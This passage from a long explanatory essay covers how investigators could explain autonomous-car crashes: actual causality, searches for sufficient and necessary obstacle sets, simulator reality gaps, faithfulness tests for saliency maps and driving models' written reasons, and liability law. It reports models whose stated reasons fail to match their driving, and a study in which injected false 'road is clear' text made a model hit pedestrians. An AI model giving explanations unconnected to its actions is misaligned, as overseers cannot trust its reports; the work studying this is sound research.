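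Holding variables fixed solves the problem of preemption. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle. But Billy's rock didn't actually hit it, so we hold "Billy's rock hits" at "no". The bottle then does not break without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle breaks without it whatever we hold fixed.

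The result depends on which variables the investigator includes. Halpern shows that adding variables for how a forest fire started can turn "part of a cause" into a cause, and he says he knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition is the right one. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) discusses a vote in which Halpern's definition makes every vote a cause, although he agrees that only two should count as causes.

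### Sufficient and necessary explanations

*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to a simulated car. A neural network uses lidar to steer the car along a track with obstacles. Each obstacle has a variable V that is 1 if the obstacle is present and 0 if the researchers have removed it. The outcome O is 1 if the car fails in the same way as before, which here means hitting the same obstacle. Without that rule, the researchers might remove one obstacle, see the car hit another and wrongly conclude that the original crash had happened again.

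A sufficient explanation is a set S of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all the others are gone. Starting from an empty track, where every V is 0:

[V_S ← 1] gives O = 1, and no smaller part of S does.

Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, added the necessary explanation. This is a set N of obstacles whose removal from the original scene changes the outcome. Starting from the full track, where every V is 1:

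[V_N ← 0] gives O = 0, and no smaller part of N does.

In their example, the car hits obstacle 6:

| Obstacles on the track | Same crash? |
|---|---|
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| All except 3 | Yes |
| All except 1 and 3 | No |
| Only 1 and 3 | No |

Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation. Removing obstacle 3 alone doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough to cause it. Removing 1 and 3 together does prevent it, so they form a necessary explanation, even though they can't cause the crash by themselves. Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent the crash, but this is uninformative because obstacle 6 is the one the car hits.

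Removing some obstacles here doesn't move the others, so holding the others fixed makes no difference. A necessary explanation is therefore a cause by Halpern's definition, and obstacles 1 and 3 are each part of a cause.

The two kinds of explanation have different uses. Engineers can collect more examples of a rare failure by keeping obstacles 3, 5 and 6 and varying everything else. To find out what to change, they need the necessary explanation. They can't reliably work out one explanation from the other, because an obstacle can also protect the car, for instance by making it steer away earlier.

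O is also 0 if the car goes on to hit a different obstacle. A necessary explanation therefore shows how to avoid this crash, but not necessarily how to get the car safely to the end of the track.

### Searching with responsibility scores

If investigators can remove any of 18 obstacles, there are 262,144 possible sets to remove. An exhaustive search tries single obstacles, then pairs, then threes, and stops at the first set that works. Yaacov and colleagues try to get there sooner:

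1. They remove random sets of obstacles, usually 50 of them, and rerun the crash each time.
2. They keep the sets that changed the outcome, except those that contain a smaller such set. Each obstacle gets a responsibility score of 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining set that includes it, or 0 if none does.
3. They rank the obstacles by score and remove the top one, then the top two, and so on until the outcome changes.
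4. They trim the result by checking whether a smaller part of it would have been enough.

Suppose the outcome changed when they removed {A, C}, {A, C, F} or {B, D, E}. They discard {A, C, F} because removing A and C was enough. A and C then score 1/2 each, B, D and E score 1/3 each, and the rest score 0. Removing A and C together avoids the crash, but removing A alone does not.

Fifty random removals give only rough scores, so the ranking may be wrong. A poor ranking slows the search, but the search still always finds a necessary explanation if removing every removable obstacle would avoid the crash. To find a sufficient explanation, Elimelech and colleagues rank obstacles the same way but keep the highest-ranked ones and remove the rest.

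The score comes from Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame*, which illustrates it with elections. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters has a responsibility of 1, because changing one vote would reverse the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, six votes would have to change, so each supporter has a responsibility of 1/6. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that these scores aren't probabilities. For example, the eleven scores of 1/6 add up to more than 1. The scores also don't measure fault, so readers could badly misread a crash report that gave a pedestrian "a responsibility of 1/2".

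### Results on simulated crashes

Elimelech and colleagues tested their search on 32 crashes with 6 to 15 obstacles. A typical sufficient explanation contained two or three of them. With 15 obstacles, their search took a median of 399 runs, including 200 random removals, compared with 1,152 for exhaustive search, and still found the smallest explanation. With six obstacles, exhaustive search needed 64 runs, so the random removals added more runs than they saved.

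Yaacov and colleagues used two simulators, LiteRacer and the more realistic MetaDrive, with twelve track configurations in LiteRacer and three in MetaDrive. For each configuration they generated 100 crashes, 20 for each number of obstacles from 15 to 19. The car had seen every obstacle, and the search could not remove the one it hit. These are the average numbers of runs in an easy case, a hard case and one from MetaDrive:

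| Track | Obstacles | Exhaustive search | Search with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteRacer, long and wide with lane shifts | 18 | 301 | 76 |
| LiteRacer, short and narrow with a wavy shape | 19 | 2,816 | 2,076 |
| MetaDrive, curve | 19 | 340 | 324 |

The scores reduced the number of runs by 75% in the easy case but by only 26% in the hard one. The true savings may be smaller, because these counts seem to leave out the 50 random removals. The lowest average in the results is 52 runs, for crashes where exhaustive search needed 161. If those 52 included the random removals, the search itself would have taken only two runs, too few for explanations that took exhaustive search so long to find. Adding 50 runs would still leave a large saving in the easy case, at 126 against 301, but would make the method slower than exhaustive search on the MetaDrive curve. Yaacov and colleagues acknowledge that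 in some MetaDrive configurations the scores don't fully make up for the overhead of estimating them.

They also tested whether necessary explanations help find a similar scene without the failure. Their method uses a third of its runs to find necessary explanations and the rest to move the obstacles in them. They compared it with DeCaF, which uses simulated successes and failures to learn where to look for a safe scene, and with random search, which moves obstacles at random and keeps the closest safe scene it finds.

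In LiteRacer, their method and random search always succeeded with 400 runs, while DeCaF sometimes failed. MetaDrive was harder. With 100 runs and 19 obstacles, the methods succeeded in the following shares of crashes:

| MetaDrive track | Necessary explanations | DeCaF | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Straight | 70% | 25% | 30% |
| Mixed | 80% | 45% | 50% |

Each success rate covers only 20 crashes, so one crash changes it by 5 percentage points. Random search did better than the new method in one case, the curve with 18 obstacles and 300 runs, with a success rate of 90% against 85%. With 400 runs, the new method had the highest success rate on every MetaDrive track.

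The more consistent advantage was that the safe scenes were closer to the original crash. On the short, narrow, wavy LiteRacer track with 19 obstacles, the average distance from the original was 0.42 with necessary explanations, 0.67 with DeCaF and 1.03 with random search. An investigator learns more from a small change that would have avoided the crash than from a completely different scene.

### From a test track to a street

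In these studies, one run is enough to test a removal, because Elimelech and colleagues assume that only the scene can change the outcome. A real car's software may not repeat its calculation exactly, and simulators can also vary between runs. If the results vary, investigators would have to compare crash rates. If the car hit our pedestrian in 12 of 20 reruns with the van and 8 of 20 without it, the difference could easily be chance. Even 20 runs per test would increase the easy search above from 76 runs to 1,520.

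The obstacles also don't move, whereas people react to each other. If an investigator deleted the Nissan from the San Francisco crash, nothing would throw the pedestrian into the Cruise car's path, but the investigator would have to decide whether she walked on or waited. If the investigator removed the van from our example, the pedestrian might see the car and not step out. The result would depend partly on the investigator's assumptions about human behaviour. Volvo dealt with a simpler version of this problem after the Tempe crash by simulating 20 combinations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle.

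Some causes are not objects that can be removed. The NTSB attributed the errors in Tempe partly to the absence of a crosswalk, but both studies treat the track layout as fixed. Deleting the woman from that scene would avoid the crash without explaining it. It would be more useful to add a crosswalk, or to remove the bicycle and leave her walking. In Santa Monica, investigators could remove the Suburban and see whether the Waymo braked earlier. They would have to choose such changes themselves, because the algorithm only searches removals.

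Closed-box tests can also lead investigators to the wrong part of the system. On Motional's test track, an emergency procedure stopped the car for a cyclist whom its planner had not recognised. Deleting the cyclist and rerunning the scene would presumably show that he had made the car stop, but not which part of the system had reacted to him. To find out, investigators would need to disable the emergency procedure or read the planner's output, so the test would no longer be closed-box.

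### Rebuilding the scene

To rerun a crash, Feng and colleagues place the recorded positions of the car and the other vehicles on a map in a simulator. This reproduces where everything was but not what it looked like. A network might respond to a reflection or an unusual coat that a graphics-based simulator doesn't draw. *SimScale* (2025) describes the gap between such simulators and reality as significant.

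Uber instead ran the recorded sensor data from Tempe through newer software. Real recordings avoid the problem of unrealistic appearance, but they show the road only from where the car was. Once the new software brakes or steers differently, the recording no longer matches what the car's sensors would record.

Developers increasingly solve this by building a three-dimensional scene from the recording. In one common method, Gaussian splatting, a computer adjusts many soft coloured blobs until they reproduce the recorded images. It can then draw the scene from nearby positions. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes how NVIDIA tests driving models this way. Its NuRec software draws the images, the driving model chooses a path, and another program, AlpaSim, moves the car and requests the next images.

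NVIDIA ran four driving models or camera set-ups through 501 recorded scenes for 20 seconds each. It counted collisions and departures from the road only while the car was within four metres of the recorded path. NuRec's images became much less realistic as the simulated car moved further from that path. This is a problem for crash investigators, who often need to know what would have happened if the car had swerved.

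OmniDreams, NVIDIA's alternative, generates video from a first image and a map of lanes and boxes. Its images remained more realistic away from the recorded path, and it ranked the four models in the same order as NuRec. A correct ranking helps a developer choose between models, but it doesn't show an investigator whether one car would have hit one person. NVIDIA used NuRec as its stand-in for reality, so the comparison doesn't show how often either simulator would reproduce a real collision.

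Deleting the van from our scene creates another problem, because the simulator has to draw whatever was behind it. If no camera recorded that area, a generative model can only fill it with something plausible. *Dash2Sim* (2026) notes that a single forward-facing camera leaves much of the scene unobserved, so the gaps are larger if the only recording comes from a dashcam.

### How closely simulated sensors match real ones

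Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues (2026), in *FlowSim*, measured how much UniAD's outputs changed when it received simulated images of recorded scenes instead of the real ones. The images came from SplatAD, a Gaussian splatting method. Detection agreement in the table measures how well the detected boxes overlap, from 0 to 1:

| Images that UniAD received | Detection agreement | Average difference in planned path |
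|---|---|---|
| Current images simulated, earlier ones real | 0.75 | 0.31 m |
| Current and earlier images simulated | 0.55 | 0.61 m |

The paths cover three seconds, and when all images were simulated, their end points differed by 1.19 metres on average. A car that misses our pedestrian by half a metre on the road could therefore hit her in the simulation. Agreement was lower when the earlier images were simulated too, probably because errors from those images remained in UniAD's memory. Changing the scene or the car's path would make accurate simulation even harder.

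Wu and colleagues propose a simulator that predicts UniAD's next bird's-eye-view map without drawing images. It uses an earlier real map and a list of where everything is, and takes 0.04 seconds. Four seconds ahead, its detection agreement was also 0.55 and the planned paths differed by 0.66 metres. The simulator could be useful for testing a planner, but it would be poor for investigating perception failures. It receives the pedestrian's position as an input and has learned what UniAD's image network usually produces for such scenes. If that network missed her because of glare, the simulated map might still include her.

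Small differences can also build up as the simulated car drives. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that UniAD's error was much larger in reconstructed scenes, where its own actions determined what it saw next, than on fixed recordings. The simulated car may therefore not crash even when investigators have changed nothing.

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of discrepancies between simulation and reality. They warn that a simulator can hide real failures or produce false ones, and cite evidence that different simulators can give different results for the same driving system. Only 61 of the studies measured more than one type of discrepancy, such as differences in both sensor data and driving behaviour, and even those measurements don't establish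 which discrepancies change a test's result.

An investigator can guard against some of this by first rerunning the crash unchanged and comparing the result with the log. If the simulated car detects the pedestrian at the same moment, forecasts the same path and hits her at the same speed, the reconstruction is probably good enough to start from. If it hits her for a different reason, the investigator would use the later tests to explain the wrong crash. This comparison needs readable records, so even closed-box testing benefits from the logs recommended under the first view.

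Investigators need to check the changed scene separately, because no log exists for it. They could repeat the most important tests in a second simulator. They could also use what Lambertenghi and colleagues call vehicle-in-the-loop testing, in which a physical car drives on a test track while a computer adds virtual road users. They could then test with real brakes and tyres whether the car stops in time once the van is gone, without putting a person in front of the car.

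## First dispute: is the stated reason the one that moved the car?

Rerunning a crash without the van tests whether the van mattered. Most of the other explanations point to something inside the system, such as a box, a bright patch on a saliency map, a value for "hidden" or a written sentence. Investigators can test these similarly by changing the claimed reason inside the network, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the planned path changes as the explanation predicts. If the car slowed because its network classed an object as a cyclist, it should no longer slow when investigators delete that cyclist from the features the planner receives.

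The result can mislead whether or not the path changes. The path may change only because the edit produced features that never occurred in training. To check for this, researchers also make a control edit, which disturbs the network about as much but should not affect the path. The path may also stay the same because the network had a second source for the same information, just as deleting the van changes nothing if a lorry also hides the pedestrian.

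### Editing boxes, maps and traffic lights

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, ran this test at the Chinese company Baidu. Their planner receives a bird's-eye-view map of learned features along with readable inputs, including a list of obstacles, a road map and the state of the traffic lights. They set one input at a time to zero and let the car drive in a simulator. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations:

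| Input set to zero | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 95.3 |
| List of obstacles | 94.9 |
| Road map | 94.6 |
| Car's current speed | 88.6 |
| Bird's-eye-view features | 51.7 |
| Traffic lights | 49.7 |
| Planned route | 20.6 |

The car drove almost as well without the list of obstacles, presumably because the bird's-eye-view features also showed where they were. If such a car hit our pedestrian, finding her in the list would not prove that the planner had used that entry. But the planner did respond to traffic lights. When the researchers changed a green light to red in its input, the car braked before the stop line.

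The effect of editing the route depended heavily on the type of edit. Removing the route ruined the driving, but replacing it with a different one hardly affected the car unless the researchers also moved the target point, another input that marks where the car should go. When they changed both, the car followed the new route and target point even towards the edge of the road.

The experiment is limited because the obstacles, map and lights came from the simulator, not from the network's own perception. The average may also hide moments when the list did matter. The Baidu researchers found that the planned path became more sensitive to the list when an obstacle appeared in front of the car.

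Supporters of readable outputs can reply that engineers should build planners that have to use them, such as MP3. UniAD also uses them in its final step, which moves the path away from cells it predicts will be occupied. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, measured the step's effect by switching it off. With the step on, the share of paths that hit something fell from 0.62% to 0.51%, but the share that crossed the edge of the road rose from 1.72% to 7.83%. The predicted occupancy therefore moved the path, sometimes off the road, and an investigator could measure how far it moved the path in any one scene.

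### Planners that relied on their own speed

The same study, by researchers at Nanjing University and NVIDIA, raised a more basic doubt about whether planners use what they perceive. It included a small network that had no cameras and received only the car's speed, acceleration, heading angle and a command such as "turn left". The researchers compared it with UniAD and VAD on nuScenes, using versions of both that also gave the planner the car's own motion. They then tampered with VAD's inputs. The table shows averages over three seconds:

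| Planner | Path error | Collisions | Crosses road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Own motion only | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD, camera images blank | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD, speed input halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |

The network without cameras matched the others on the first two measures, the usual ones at the time. VAD detected nothing when its images were blank, but its path error rose by only 9 centimetres. Halving the speed it received made the error more than eight times as large. In most scenes, then, the objects that VAD detected can't have been the main reason for its path.

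This is partly because the car drives straight in about 74% of nuScenes, where continuing as before is usually correct. The cameras mattered more in the difficult minority of scenes. When the cameras were blanked, the share of paths that crossed the road edge rose by half, and collisions rose by nearly two thirds. Crashes are also more likely to come from these difficult scenes.

Later benchmarks made this shortcut less rewarding. NAVSIM, for example, gives a zero score to any plan that leaves the drivable area. In Baidu's simulator, where the car's actions affect what happens next, removing the bird's-eye-view features hurt driving performance far more than removing the speed input.

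The problem persists, however. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained vision-language models to drive on about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a collection of real recordings released by Motional. They simulated the models' plans for three seconds among recorded traffic that did not react. A model that used cameras and wrote out its reasoning scored 92.4 out of 100, while one that did neither scored 92.5. When they removed the text describing the car's motion and route from the model with cameras and reasoning, the score fell to 79.2.

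They also gave a model slightly false information about the car's motion. Adding a sideways speed equal to a tenth of the car's forward speed shifted the end of the planned path by 5.9 metres on average, about twice as far as that drift would have carried the car. In another test, they mirrored the car's recent path, so a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every sample they inspected, the model wrote a correct reason for turning one way but planned a path that turned the other way.

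### Saliency maps and random weights

A saliency map is supposed to show what a trained network responded to, so it should change if the network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tests this by randomizing the weights, either all at once or layer by layer, and comparing the maps before and after. For a tiny network that computes 3x₁ + x₂, the simplest kind of map gives the two inputs an importance of 3 and 1. If the weights change to 0.2 and 5, the map changes with them. A method that only traces the outlines of objects would produce much the same map before and after its network's weights were randomized.

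A second test compares the maps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels, which can't have learned anything useful about what the images show. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, depended on neither the weights nor the training data. The simplest gradient maps changed a great deal. But the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that passing such tests is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong thing.

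Defenders of the failed methods blame the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that a method's result on the test depends on the images and the task. In its experiments, each image contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each network, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. This shows that the method can work when only one object matters and people know which, but nobody knows the correct map for a street scene in advance.

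*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended the two tests to networks that find objects, but no version for a driving planner seems to have been published. Some driving studies allow a different check because they both mapped a model's attention and edited what it attended to. In one of Song and colleagues' models, about 19% of the final layer's attention went to the model's written reasoning while it generated its path. When they replaced the decision in a closely related model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, that model's score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. The two models had different final training, and the path can change somewhat without affecting the score, but the share of attention that the reasoning receives evidently need not match its influence on the path.

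Attention was a better guide to the importance of the images, which received less than 2% of the attention and which a model could do without. An attention map can therefore still suggest what to test. If the map is bright over the cyclist, an investigator can blank out the cyclist in one run and a patch of the same size elsewhere in another, then compare the paths the model plans.

### Several causal accounts of one network

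To test whether a network follows a causal model, researchers swap its features between inputs. But if they can match those features to the causal model's variables in any way they like, the network can pass every swap for more than one causal model.

Suppose a network condenses each scene into one number, h, and brakes whenever h is above 0.25:

| In the road | h | Account 1: number of people | Account 2: anyone there? |
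|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.1 | 0 | No |
| Pedestrian and cyclist | 0.4 | 2 | Yes |
| Pedestrian only | 0.6 | 1 | Yes |
| Cyclist only | 0.7 | 1 | Yes |

On the first account, the network counts people and brakes if there is at least one. On the second, it only checks whether anyone is there. Both accounts correctly predict whether the car brakes for every value of h we swap in, so we can't tell from the swaps which is right. The lookup table in the third column does the counting, not the network.

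Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a far more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the matching can be arbitrarily complicated, so passing the swaps is then no evidence of how the network works.

The usual remedy is to allow only simple matches, such as linear ones, in which a variable increases steadily as the features move in one direction. That rules out the first account, because h would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.4 as the count went from 0 to 2, then rise further as the count fell to 1. The second account still fits, with a single cut-off at 0.25. But Sutter and colleagues reply that the definition of a causal match doesn't require it to be linear, and that without this restriction there is no principled way to decide how complicated a match may be.

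*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the approach by treating the limits as part of the claim, so anyone who says that a network carries out a procedure must also say which operations on its features count as evidence. The paper concedes that the right limits are uncertain. For instance, some small networks trained to repeat sequences store them in a clearly non-linear way, though the paper reports no known case in which a large pretrained language model represents a causal variable this way.

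That gives some support to linear matching, but driving networks may differ. The best evidence for driving networks is probably Taş and Wagner's finding that moving a forecaster's features along one direction changed the speed it predicted almost in proportion.

This objection applies less to Thérien and Czarnecki's tracker than to an explanation worked out after training. Its engineers would choose which features stand for "hidden" before training, so they couldn't search afterwards for a match that happened to work. For a network already on the road, investigators could get some of the same protection by choosing the match on one set of recordings before testing it on the crash.

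### Editing the car's written reason

"Slowing for the cyclist" can be a faithful explanation in two ways. The words themselves may have influenced the car's path, or they may correctly identify the cyclist as what influenced it. The second is possible even if the words came from a separate model that only describes the driving. We can test the first by editing the sentence and the second by removing the cyclist from the images, checking each time whether the path changes.

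In October 2026, researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, published *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They tested four models that write reasons before planning: AutoVLA, ORION and two versions of NVIDIA's Alpamayo. For each scene, they deleted the model's reason or rewrote it to state a different decision, such as changing "nudge left" to "nudge right". They kept the images the same and measured how far the planned path moved.

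A model might react to any change of wording, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

effect = D(path after edit, original path) − D(path after paraphrase, original path)

D is the average distance between two paths. If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect is 0.6 metres. For scale, the researchers also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras:

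| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |

The first three rows come from 349 real driving events, and ORION's row comes from 799 nuScenes scenes. Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. For ORION, reversing the decision in the text had no more effect than paraphrasing it. Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning, but the largest effect was about a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras.

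Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason shifted its planned path no further than rewording the reason did. A false reason could misdirect the model, but with no reason it planned much the same path, probably because the part that generates the path also receives image features. After a crash, an investigator therefore couldn't assume that the car would have driven differently if the model had written no reason.

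A few months earlier, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) had judged Alpamayo 1.5 more favourably in *VLADriveBench*. They replaced the model's stated reasons while it drove along an empty road in a simulator. When the text mentioned a pedestrian who wasn't there, the model planned to travel 0.35 metres less over the next two seconds. These reductions added up, and after 5.9 seconds the car was 15 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. Putting the model's own text back in the same way changed nothing, so the editing process did not cause the braking.

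They then placed a real obstacle in the simulated road and repeatedly told the model that the road was clear and it should accelerate. Without this text, the model always stopped. With it, the model hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. It never hit a stopped car that blocked the lane. The false text could override the images when the obstacle was small, but not when it was large and obvious.

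ORION's words also affected its planned path, but not because of what they meant. A sentence that accompanied braking shortened the path by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it by 0.85 metres. Yet near a crossing pedestrian, ORION's stated action matched its driving 92% of the time, compared with 47% for Alpamayo 1.5, so anyone who judged the two models by that match would have trusted the wrong one.

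The two studies' findings are closer than their conclusions suggest. Both found that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to what its reasons mean, and that the released version of Alpamayo-R1, which lacks the reinforcement learning stage, generally does so less. The Uber researchers regard the effects they measured as upper limits, because Alpamayo may have relied more on text when the simulator's images differed from the recordings it learned from. The other study used a harsh standard for comparison, which was blanking every camera. Its rewritten decision still moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by about 2.1 metres, enough to determine whether a car hits someone.

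The effect also varies between scenes. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons and its path did not change at all, but they tried this on only one scene. Their main experiment asked 13 models causal questions about traffic, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The quality of a model's answers was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of its planning (−0.1). A model that explains traffic well may therefore still explain its own driving poorly.

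### Removing what the reason mentions

The KAIST researchers also tested whether the reasons named the right object. They edited the camera images to remove the object a model had cited, along with its shadows and reflections, and ran the model again. They did this for 425 cited objects across the two Alpamayo models and AutoVLA. The new reasons never mentioned the erased object as if it were still there, which gives the fourth view some support. But the new path did not always match the new reason. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 switched from "nudge right" to "nudge left" but still planned roughly the same path.

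Even without any editing, Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in 71 of the 155 scenes where the output included a direction, no better than chance. AutoVLA's path matched in 187 of 202 on nuScenes. The measure may understate how often Alpamayo's path follows its stated direction, because a car that nudges left on a road that bends right can still end up to the right of where it started.

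Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, took the shape of the road into account. They examined 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's reasons by hand and rejected a third, mostly for describing something the images did not support. Of the 100 sound reasons, 74 matched the path. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. They therefore propose that the car check its reasons against its paths while driving. The same check could help after a crash, since a path that contradicts the stated reason rules that reason out. A match is much weaker evidence that the stated reason moved the car, as ORION shows.

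NVIDIA has tried to address this by rewarding agreement between words and path during training, and the stronger response of Alpamayo 1.5 suggests that this helps. But Nguyen and colleagues point out that the more closely a car follows its stated reasons, the more dangerous a false reason becomes. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) proposes a way to adjust how strongly the text influences Alpamayo's path. An investigator could also use this method to reduce the text's influence gradually and see whether the car still brakes.

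### A decisive test for a car on the road

Suppose a car hit our pedestrian after writing "slowing for the cyclist", and the company saved its sensor data, its network and its random choices. Investigators could settle whether the cyclist was the reason for slowing as follows:

1. They rerun the last few seconds unchanged and confirm that the planned path matches the log.
2. They write down what the explanation predicts, for example that without the cyclist the car would have kept to 40 km/h.
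3. They delete the sentence, then restore it and remove the cyclist from the images, then do both.
4. They make control edits of similar size, such as paraphrasing the sentence and erasing a parked bicycle.
5. They change the rival causes, including the car's record of its own speed and recent path.
6. They repeat all this with different random choices and in similar recorded scenes, and add a cyclist to scenes that had none.

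Suppose the car still brakes when investigators remove the sentence, but does not brake in 19 of 20 runs when they remove the cyclist, and the control edits change nothing. Then the sentence was true, even though it did not cause the braking. If the car brakes with or without the cyclist, but not when investigators alter its recent speed, it was probably continuing to slow down because it had already been slowing, and the stated reason was false. If it stops braking only when investigators remove both the sentence and the cyclist, either one was enough to make it brake.

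The same procedure works for a box, a variable such as "hidden", or even an unnamed component like the three that Motzkus and Bernhard switched off, except that you edit the features instead of the sentence.

To explain why the car did not stop for the pedestrian, investigators would have to find a change that makes it stop, such as strengthening the network's features for her to the level it normally produces for someone in plain view. That change should work in this scene and similar ones, without making the car brake on empty roads. None of the experiments described here used the network of a commercial robotaxi. Outsiders could test Alpamayo because NVIDIA released its weights, but for most cars on the road, only the manufacturer could run this test or give investigators what they need to run it.

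## Second dispute: do investigators and courts need the network's reason?

Whether companies should have to give investigators what they need for such a test depends on whether anyone needs the result. A court might be able to decide who was at fault for hitting the pedestrian in our example without learning what the network responded to.

### A right to the reason, or a test of conduct

Some people hold that passengers, victims and courts deserve the reason for a decision that hurt someone. The passenger in Thérien and Czarnecki's paper wants it just to understand what happened. Another argument comes from criminal law, where guilt often depends on what somebody intended or foresaw. A chapter on criminal fault, *the knowledge of causes and the secret motions of things*, argues that intent and causality need fresh scrutiny because an automated driving system's algorithms interpret a situation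 in a way the driver can't easily follow. Giannini and Kwik's *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes* (2023) likewise attributes the difficulty of deciding whom to prosecute to the characteristics of modern AI.

Others reply that courts have never looked inside a human driver's head. They compare what the driver did with what a careful driver would have done, and they could judge a car the same way. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, propose a legal fiction, the "computer driver", to make this possible. Under the test Koopman and Widen set out in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, a court or jury could find the computer driver negligent whenever it took less care than an attentive, unimpaired human would have taken in similar circumstances. The manufacturer would then be responsible for the harm.

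The comparison is with a reasonable driver, not an average one. The average includes drivers who are tired or looking at their phones, so a car could have fewer crashes than average and still have been careless in this one.

Suppose our pedestrian steps out from behind the van 15 metres ahead of the car. The distance a driver needs to stop is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking rate. With a reaction time of one second and braking of 7 metres per second squared, the results are:

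| Speed | Reaction time | Stopping distance | Hits her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 1 s | 19.9 m | Yes |
| 30 km/h | 1 s | 13.3 m | No |
| 40 km/h | 0.3 s | 12.2 m | No |

Suppose the car hit her after passing the van at 40 km/h. Under the conduct test, the manufacturer is liable if a careful driver would have slowed to 30 km/h, whatever the network responded to. If a careful driver would not have slowed down, an attentive human would have hit her too, and the manufacturer has a good defence even if its software could have reacted in 0.3 seconds but didn't.

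Human drivers explain themselves in court, and the explanation can matter. A driver who swerved to miss a child has a better excuse than one who swerved for no reason. But the conduct test can take this into account without establishing what the driver was thinking, because the court can ask whether there was a child in the road. A right to a reason could make matters worse if companies satisfied it with sentences like Alpamayo's, which can be plausible without having affected what the car did.

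The test works less well when a car behaves in a way no human would. People know roughly what an attentive driver can see and predict, so a jury can infer a lot from a human's mistake. If a car stops abruptly on an empty road, the jury can call that careless, but it can't infer whether the car will do it again.

Koopman and Widen's proposal also covers crashes in which control passes from the computer to a person, and explains how to divide the blame between them. To divide it, a court needs to know who was in control and when, which is much easier to record than the network's reason.

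### What a recall or a design-defect claim must prove

The conduct test is a proposal, but US law already offers two other routes, recalls and product liability claims, and they treat the network's reason differently.

A manufacturer must recall vehicles with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can find such a defect from how vehicles perform. In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that the government could prove a defect by showing a significant number of failures, without identifying the engineering cause. By that reasoning, a long record of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses could support a recall even if nobody knew why the cars did it.

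After a single crash, investigators have no list of incidents, but the network's internal reason can show much of what a list would. If tests showed that the network ignored anyone standing beside a van when the sun was low, one crash would reveal a risk in every car with that software. The reason also matters once a recall begins, because the company has to fix the fault. Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after its recall, so its first update evidently did not fix the fault.

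In a design-defect claim, an injured person generally has to show that an unreasonably dangerous design caused the injury. Many courts expect the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. Others ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Rerunning the crash with an alternative design could provide strong evidence without any explanation of the original network's features, as rerunning the Tempe crash with Uber's newer software did.

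Causation is where the reason is most likely to change the result. Suppose our pedestrian's family claims that the car needed lidar because its cameras missed her in the glare:

| What the evidence shows | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| The network missed her, and detects her when engineers remove the glare | Supports it |
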